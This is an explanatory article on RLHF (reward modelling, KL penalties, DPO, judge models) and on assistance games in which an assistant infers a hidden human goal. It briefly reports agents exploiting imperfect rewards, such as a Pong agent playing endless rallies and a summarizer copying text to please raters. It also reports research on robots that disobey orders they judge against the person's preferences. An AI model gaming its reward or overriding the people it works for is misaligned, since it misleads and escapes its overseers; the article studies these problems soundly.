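# Learning from human preferences as a cooperative game: RLHF with a reward model, and how uncertainty decides which comparisons to ask for

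## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. For language models, a person usually reads a prompt and two possible responses and picks the better one. A separate network learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that this network scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and the developers of Claude, Llama and many other assistants have used it since.

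One can also describe RLHF as a cooperative game between a person and a model. The person knows, at least roughly, what a good response looks like. The model has to infer this from the person's answers, and both do well if it succeeds. Because people's time costs money, it would be useful to know whether the model's uncertainty about what people want can show which comparisons are worth asking for. Both the analogy and the answer to this question depend on what training does with a single comparison.

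The language model being trained is called the *policy* because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A *comparison* is one prompt with two responses, and a *rater* is the person who says which response is better. Raters are mostly paid contractors and seldom the people who will use the model.

### Why developers collect choices

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and does more of whatever earns reward, needs a number for every outcome. A video game's score provides one, but an instruction like "be helpful" does not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. A rough substitute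 is easy enough to write, but the robot would then maximise the substitute, which may not produce the intended behaviour.

Language has the same difficulty. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and some rest. The advice is nearly identical. Most people could say which reply they would rather get, but hardly anyone could write a rule that picks out the preferred reply for every prompt a model might receive.

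Demonstrations get around part of this by having the model imitate good answers that people write. But people can only demonstrate behaviour they can produce, while a rater only has to recognise it. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that nobody can easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and no human shape should move. Anyone can still watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

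Raters choose between responses instead of marking them out of ten partly because people struggle to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this early in their work on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and their tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful as scores. Christiano and colleagues also tested the effect on learning. On simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on true scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither consistently beat the other.

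### From a base model to labelled comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work treats as standard. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, then reused it for ChatGPT.

RLHF starts from a model that has only learned to continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more questions about capitals. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches it to answer instead. Raters write good responses to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in this case, and the model is trained to predict those responses word by word. The policy starts as a copy of this fine-tuned model. Another copy is frozen and serves as the *reference model*, which later training uses to measure how far the policy has moved.

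The developer next collects comparisons. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the developer can sample several different responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the rater had to read the prompt only once. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing each prompt's comparisons together fixed this.

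About 40 contractors supplied the labels, which covered 33,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customer meant and skip prompts they could not understand. A label is therefore a contractor's opinion of what someone else wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this could differ from what the person actually wanted.

Raters also disagree with each other. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a study by Ziegler and colleagues, raters chose the best of four responses, so random picking would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their contractors only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it is *label noise* that remains even when raters are careful, because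 two decent responses are often close in quality. Collecting more labels will not make people unanimous about them.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. What it needs is a link between those numbers and the raters' choices. The standard link is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

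$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap between the scores moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, calculating the odds of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings.

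Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible under this formula. For one comparison in which the rater chose y_w over y_l, that means making the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives one response a score of 1.2 and another 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first response with probability 0.73. If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks the other one, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. A label that agrees with the prediction widens the gap, with a gradient of size 0.27, while a label that disagrees narrows it, with a gradient of size 0.73. If 73 raters in every 100 choose the first response, these gradients cancel and the gap stays at 1. Training therefore sets the gap between two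 scores according to how often raters disagree.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.2, with the same probability and the same loss. Each comparison involves two responses to the *same* prompt, so a different constant could be added for every prompt without changing how well the scores fit the labels. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Developers set the overall level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses.

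The Bradley-Terry model is convenient but inaccurate in known ways. It gives each response a single number, so it can't represent preferences that run in cycles. It also underestimates how often people pick the worse response when the gap between the two numbers is wide. At a gap of 10, the predicted rate is about once in 22,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

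InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted the choices of the raters whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, about as often as those raters agreed with each other. For raters whose labels were not used in training, the figure was 69.6%. This small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the quirks of a few contractors, although the same company had hired both groups from the same vendors.

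### Training the policy against the scores

Once the developer has a reward model, human raters no longer need to judge every response. During training, the policy responds to a sampled prompt and the reward model scores the response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small, on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Each prompt is a separate episode in which the policy responds once, and its response does not affect which prompt comes next.

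Left alone, this process goes wrong. The reward model learned from responses that resemble the reference model's, and a policy that pursues its scores hard enough drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual safeguard is a *KL penalty*, a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big].$$

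Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree completely. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. The penalty limits the harm from a faulty reward model, and it can also preserve qualities that raters don't judge. In one task of Ziegler and colleagues, raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

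This objective has an exact solution, which explains a lot about what RLHF does:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the best policy because the objective for each prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy can't change log Z(x), and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

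Suppose the two earlier responses, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, are the only ones possible, and the reference model writes each half of the time. With β at 1, the better response gets a weight of e^1.2 and the other gets e^0.2, so the probability of the better response rises from 0.5 to 0.73. With β at 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is smaller, and the probability rises to 0.88. With β at 0.1, the policy would almost always write the better response.

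The penalty makes a partial shift toward the better response score higher than a complete one. At β = 1, the reference model, which gives each response half the time, has an average reward of 0.70 and no penalty. A policy that always gives the better response has a reward of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.69, so it scores 0.51, which is worse than no training. A policy that gives the better response with probability 0.73 scores 0.82. Raters would also choose the better response with probability 0.73. The two probabilities match because the solution has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula when the two responses start out equally likely and β is 1.

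The optimal policy depends a good deal on the reference model. If the reference model wrote the better response only one time in ten, training to the optimum would raise that probability to 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.45 at β = 0.5, so the policy would still give the response people like less more often than not. Comparisons leave the scores undetermined up to an added constant, but this does not affect the optimal policy, because Z(x) absorbs any constant added to both scores.

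Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every response the model could write. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error, and does not always reach it. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a small model and a known reward, a classifier of positive reviews, for which they could estimate the best achievable result by drawing very many samples and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, the number used in their main experiments, the model still fell significantly short of that estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap.

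### Leaving out the reward model

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, turns the exact solution around. If π* follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from π*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the policy π in place of π* leaves a loss that contains no reward model:

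$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

One can train the policy on this directly, with ordinary supervised learning on labelled comparisons. In the running example at β = 1, policy probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, against reference probabilities of 0.5 each, recover the score gap of 1. DPO still has a reward model, in a sense, written in terms of the policy's own probabilities.

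*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and reported that it matched or outperformed PPO with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with simpler code and steadier training. However, Lambert summarizes later comparisons as placing DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning. The main suspected reasons are that DPO often trains on responses written by another model and that it only has to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. It often does so by making both less likely, the rejected one more so, and it is not well understood where the lost probability goes. Developers still use DPO widely because it is much easier to run.

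### Labels gathered once, or in rounds

The developer could go through these steps only once, collecting labels on the reference model's responses, fitting the reward model and then training the policy. But the policy changes during training while the reward model stays fixed. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, the reward model learned from the initial model's outputs, most of which deserve low scores, so its scores diverge from human judgement at the high end, where a trained policy's responses tend to fall.

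The remedy is to sample responses from the current policy, have raters label them, refit the reward model and repeat. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered every label at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies. The agent was maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the goal.

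For language the evidence is more mixed. Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy whose reward model they kept refitting on fresh labels with one whose reward model used only labels of the original model's samples. Raters preferred the first policy's summaries of Reddit posts 64% of the time according to the paper's results table (71% according to its introduction), and its summaries of news articles 65% of the time. On the simpler tasks of writing cheerful or vivid continuations, the two policies performed equally well. The experiments were expensive, with few repeats, and the results were noisy. On the Reddit posts, for example, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Fresh labels probably helped with summaries, but it is hard to say by how much.

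Continuous collection was also hard to run. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time anyone noticed a careless rater, the bad labels had already been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, and later work at OpenAI followed this advice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes sampling, labelling and training as three steps to repeat in turn. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their steps could be repeated indefinitely, though most of their comparisons used outputs from the supervised model.

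Other companies relied more on repeated rounds of collection. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes training a new model in each round and showing raters responses from several snapshots at once. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that both Anthropic and Meta, in its work on Llama 2, ran these rounds roughly weekly, and that human evaluations showed significant gains. Meta began with 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and kept them in its training data throughout. In each round, developers must also decide which of the current policy's responses to show raters next, a decision that one-off collection mostly avoids.

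Whether the labeled responses must come from the current policy is less settled than this history suggests. Lambert reports that large teams plan around this assumption but that it is not well documented. Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained without following it. The DPO stage for each used preferred responses from one large outside model and rejected responses from a tiny one, on the theory that a model learns more from a clear difference in quality than from familiar wording.

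### How the method reached language models

The pipeline took about five years to assemble. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Raters compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per choice. The system picked the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. With 700 human labels, most of the simulated robots performed almost as well as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 labels and gave less consistent results. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. These policies began as random networks, so there was no useful reference model to keep them close to.

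Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a language model, GPT-2, which introduced the reference model and the KL penalty. For cheerful or vivid writing, 5,000 labels were enough for raters to prefer the trained model to the original at least 86% of the time. With 60,000 labels for summarization, the model learned to copy, which the raters rewarded but was not quite what the researchers intended. On the news articles, 98% of the sentences in its summaries came word for word from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases, but they liked the article's first three sentences even better. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that raters working quickly had checked for copied sentences as a shortcut.

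The third step was to train on a wider range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues used requests from OpenAI's customers, which included writing stories, brainstorming, answering questions and rewriting text. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

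### Where the training signal comes from now

Language models no longer learn from human comparisons alone. Lambert, writing in November 2026, describes three main ingredients in the training that follows pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, preference training of the kind described above, and reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. In the third, a program checks the response, for example by testing whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. This requires neither a human rater nor a reward model.

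Training has shifted quickly from human comparisons toward reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Tülu 3, an open model the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, used about a million comparisons and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model around long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and used preference reward models only in the final stage, for general prompts. By 2026 several developers, including NVIDIA and Xiaomi, were training separate specialist models with a great deal of reinforcement learning and then merging their skills into one model. According to Lambert, this kind of training accounts for most of the current innovation and a fast-growing share of the computing.

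Preference training is still used where the quality of a response is a matter of taste and can't be checked automatically. However, much of the labelling is now done by *judge models*, which are language models or reward models that compare responses in place of human raters. Price is the obvious reason. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the first large documented case, had a model choose between two responses using a written principle. Most popular public DPO datasets now consist of such machine labels. In a newer variant, a model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and then grades responses against it, which extends reinforcement learning to questions that no program can check.

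Judge models make different mistakes from people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels are consistent but heavily biased. Judge models have favored long answers and text that resembles their own. Collecting more labels tends to average out noise but not a shared bias, so a hundred thousand cheap labels can all be biased in the same direction. In academic tests, machine labels still often do about as well as human ones, particularly on chat. Some later work gets better results by sending the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a judge model.

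The mix of human and machine labels used to train the leading commercial models is not public. Lambert, whose own experience is mainly with open models, reports that the big laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage and spend accordingly, with a small contract costing about half a million dollars over six weeks. As of 2026, no open model's developers have released all of its human comparisons along with a description of how they collected them. Many teams new to the method skip human raters and start from machine labels or another team's reward model.

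## Games in which an assistant must learn a hidden goal

The *assistance game* is the mathematical model behind the view of RLHF as a cooperative game. A person and an assistant work on a task and share one payoff, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the game its standard definition, and many researchers call it CIRL after the title. RLHF fits a restricted version in which the person does little more than label comparisons.

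### The rules

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen as its example. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato), but can't say which. On each turn, the person and the assistant each add one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both earn 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise.

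Formally, the game is a tuple ⟨S, {𝒜_H, 𝒜_A}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

- S is the set of world states, which both players can see. In the kitchen, a state is the list of ingredients prepared so far.
- 𝒜_H and 𝒜_A are the actions open to the human and to the assistant.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible goals. The true goal θ stays the same throughout, and only the human sees it.
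- R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) is the payoff, which is the same for both players.
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which the starting state and the goal come. Both players know it, and it serves as the assistant's prior over goals.
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count.

On every step both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. They are trying to maximize the same quantity:

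$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{A,t};\, \theta)\Big].$$

The assistant shares this payoff, but its strategy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen. If it could also observe the payoffs, it could often work out the goal from them.

The game is cooperative because both players receive the same payoff, and it is a game of partial information because they know different things. The assistant has no aims of its own, so the only source of conflict is that it doesn't know θ. An employee, by contrast, may want things that the employer does not, and economists study contracts that would align their interests. Neither player in the game is rewarded separately for teaching or learning, but they do both because a better-informed assistant increases their shared payoff.

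Ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) has the assistant watch someone act and infer which reward function would make that behaviour optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning will learn to seek coffee for itself instead of for the person. The shared payoff fixes this by making the person's reward the assistant's objective. The second flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently and alone, so it leaves out teaching and questions. Making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

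### Reducing two players to one

Finding the best pair of strategies looks very hard, because each player could base every action on everything they have seen so far, and each would have to reason about what the other had concluded. The computing time for cooperative problems of this general kind is doubly exponential.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players can see. Before each turn, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich, and tomato if you want soup". The coordinator is a single decision-maker who cannot see one part of the state, θ, so the game becomes a *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which has standard algorithms. Any pair of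 strategies in the game has a counterpart in this POMDP with the same payoff.

The assistant therefore does not have to remember the whole history. At least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the assistant's *belief*, meaning the probability it gives to each possible goal.

The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. Each player in the kitchen has four actions, so two recipes allow 4² = 16 rules for the person, or 64 combinations with the assistant's actions. Ten recipes would allow over four million combinations. Malik and colleagues reduced the choices to the assistant's four actions. Because the person knows the goal, their method can calculate the person's best action directly once a plan fixes how the assistant will respond to each possible action. The method also allows for people who make mistakes, as long as their chance of choosing an action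 depends on how good it is. Large games remain difficult. *AssistanceZero* (2025), in which the assistant faces more than 10^400 possible goals, lists planning under uncertainty as one of the two main obstacles.

The reduction also assumes that the players can agree on their strategies before the person learns the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed strategy.

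The assistant's problem is simpler when the person's behaviour is fixed, so that it depends on the state and the goal but not on what the assistant believes or plans. The assistant can then treat the person as part of the environment. The goal is a hidden part of the state, and every human action is evidence about it. After seeing action a_H, the assistant updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a_H \mid s, \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

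The assistant then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, counting both the immediate payoff and how much the resulting evidence will help later. This is a POMDP with one player and no coordinator, unless the person responds to the assistant's beliefs, because then changing the assistant's plan also changes how the person behaves.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking a question is one of the actions an assistant can take. Suppose a user types "Shorten this report", and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user wanting a summary and 0.4 to the user wanting the full text trimmed. The right choice scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. Without asking, the assistant's best choice is to write a summary, which scores 0.6 on average. If the user always answers correctly, asking first raises this to 1. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the interruption lowers the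 score by less than 0.4.

Now suppose the user's answer is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because they skim the question. If they answer "summary", the probability that they want a summary rises from 0.6 to 0.86. If they answer "trimmed", it falls to 0.27. Either way the assistant should do what the user says, and it will be right 80% of the time. Asking now adds only 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if the burden on the user counts for no more than that.

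If the assistant had started out 90% sure that the user wanted a summary, acting immediately would earn an expected reward of 0.9. The same noisy answer would move the probability up to 0.97 or down to 0.69. The assistant should write a summary in either case, so the answer would give it information without increasing its expected reward.

The general formula compares the best expected payoff after hearing the answer with the best one available now:

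$$\text{value of asking} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)\mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)].$$

In this example, the value of asking is zero unless the answer is more reliable than the guess it would replace, but this depends on the stakes being equal. Suppose a user who wanted a trimmed text would lose 5 if the assistant summarized instead, because the summary overwrites the only copy. With the 0.9 prior, summarizing without asking now earns only 0.4 on average. If the user answered "trimmed", summarizing would carry a 31% chance of losing 5, so the assistant would trim the text instead. This makes the noisy question worth 0.3.

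### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that once the assistant can get no more evidence about the goal, it does best by acting as if the true goal were the average of the possible goals, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Its uncertainty is therefore useful only while it can still learn more. They used this result to show that an expert who acts as though alone can teach the assistant badly.

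In their example, a person and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the assistant initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Take θ = 0.49, which makes staples worth very slightly more. An expert working alone makes two staples and earns 1.02, where one of each would have earned 1. An assistant that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. The person could have led the assistant to make fifty of each by making one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

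Making one of each earns 1 now and 50 later, while making two staples followed by 90 more earns 92(1 − θ). These totals are equal at θ = 41/92, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92. The person should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas the lone expert does so only at 0.5. An assistant that knows the person does this still does best by making 50 of each after seeing one of each, so neither player has a reason to change.

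Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a larger simulation, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to collect rewards alone. When the person acted only to collect reward, they went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. When the person chose a path to teach the robot, it passed through both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching paths. It also learned best when it expected the person to be good but imperfect. A robot that expects perfection predicts the same path for many different reward functions, so the person cannot show it which one is right.

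### Treating actions as signals

If people teach, an assistant can learn more by interpreting their actions as teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) takes this idea from research on how people teach each other. Its simulated person is *pedagogic*, choosing actions partly for what the assistant will conclude from them. Its assistant is *pragmatic*, taking into account that the person chooses actions this way, much as a listener notices what a speaker could have said but didn't.

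In one of the games, the person wants soup while the assistant expects to make salad. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, the pragmatic assistant infers that the goal is soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added it. In a version with four recipes and a person who makes occasional mistakes, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). With a very erratic person, the figures were 29% and 24%, so the method needs people who act with some consistency.

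*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which a person cannot correct an assistant that uses ordinary IRL. The person and the assistant are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, one on top of the other. The person places the third block and the assistant places the fourth. A low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

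An assistant that assumes the person is working alone expects someone who wants the low shape to always start at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape to start there half the time. If its prior probability for the low shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 1/4 rises to 0.4, so the assistant still considers the tall shape more likely and completes it by putting the last block on top. It would also have completed the tall shape if the person had started on top. Whenever the prior is below 1/3, the person cannot get the low shape, whatever they do.

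The pragmatic assistant solves this. Someone who wants the tall shape can start on top without giving up any value or risking confusion, so a block at the side must mean the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies in games where each goal has its own signal that the person can send without giving up value. Many games don't meet this condition. In the office-supplies example, the person had to give up some value to send the signal.

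Signals also need an agreed meaning. Fisac and colleagues describe a person with a red button and a blue button, and an assistant that can fetch a red or a blue object. Matching the colours is the obvious convention, but swapping them works just as well if both players do it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that two players can arrive at a convention through repeated play, even if the person's goal changes between rounds. Unlike in the original game, the assistant sees the payoff after each round. Over many rounds, the paper's algorithms earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless fast randomized methods can solve every problem in the class NP, which few researchers expect. The person also has to follow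 a prescribed algorithm, so the result is weaker evidence that ordinary users will coordinate with an assistant than that coordination is possible.

### If the prior leaves out the true goal

Bayes' rule only moves probability among the goals that the prior includes. If the true goal starts with a probability of zero, no evidence will raise that probability, and the assistant may become very sure of a wrong goal.

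In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a simulated robot that can disregard orders. Because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that learns those preferences from earlier orders can do better than one that always obeys, provided its model is right. When the model omitted features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still reached the best possible performance in the end. According to Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a robot whose model omits features that matter to the person goes on making mistakes indefinitely, even with more experience.

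The obvious remedy is to include too many possible goals rather than too few, although this makes planning harder. Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led to the same action. If the model is complete, the actions should almost always match. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. However, the test relies on a particular way of estimating preferences (maximum likelihood), and it can't identify what is missing.

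A more radical approach is to stop inferring goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even slightly wrong reward functions can lead to harmful behaviour, and proposes training the assistant to increase the person's influence over outcomes. This method doesn't need a list of goals, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to summarize a report or trim it.

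### If the assistant misunderstands people

An assistant whose prior includes the right goals can still draw the wrong conclusions if it is mistaken about how people act on those goals. A pragmatic assistant assumes that people are teaching it, but they may just be doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared this mistake with the opposite one, in which the assistant takes a teacher's actions literally. They proved that, in any game with a shared payoff, treating someone who is just doing the task as a teacher never gives a better result than taking a teacher's actions literally.

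The proof is short. Let H₀ be a person who ignores the assistant and A₀ the assistant's best response to them. Let H₁ be a person who adapts to A₀, and A₁ the best response to H₁. The payoffs U then satisfy

$$U(H_1, A_1) \ge U(H_1, A_0) \ge U(H_0, A_0) \ge U(H_0, A_1).$$

The first and last steps hold because A₁ and A₀ are best responses. The middle step holds because adapting to A₀ does not make the person worse off.

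The block game gives the same order. Suppose one person in four wants the low shape, and the assistant's prior reflects this. The table shows the share of people who get the shape they want.

| | Person ignores the assistant | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant takes actions literally | 75% | 75% |
| Assistant is pragmatic | 62.5% | 100% |

The pragmatic assistant does badly with people who ignore it because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, which leads the assistant to build the low one.

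Milli and Dragan also tested the two assistants on demonstrations by 60 people, who moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or took away points. Some knew that a learner would see their moves and that they would earn a bonus if it did well. Even for them, the pragmatic assistant did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspected that people vary in how much they teach, but having the assistant estimate this for each person made no difference. They also found that a model can predict people's actions better without inferring their goals more accurately. This is because prediction depends only on how likely an action is under the person's actual goal, while inference also depends on how likely it is under the other goals.

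Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to people's actions, which gives them more control even when its model of them is wrong. In the block game, anyone who learns the convention can get either shape from the pragmatic assistant, while nobody can get the low shape from the literal one. This argument is good for an assistant that people use every day, but weaker for one that has to interpret a stranger's first request.

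In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant infers a person's biases and goals together and gives advice instead of acting, so the person still makes the decision. The assistant must still assume something about people, because strange behaviour can come from a strange goal or from a mistake in pursuing an ordinary one.

### If people do not know what they want

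The person in an assistance game knows θ from the start. Real people often have to discover what they like, for example by trying several ways of arranging a desk. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a set of slot-machine arms that pay out with unknown probabilities. In each round the person asks for an arm, and the assistant decides which one to pull. The person then sees whether it paid, but the assistant sees only the person's requests.

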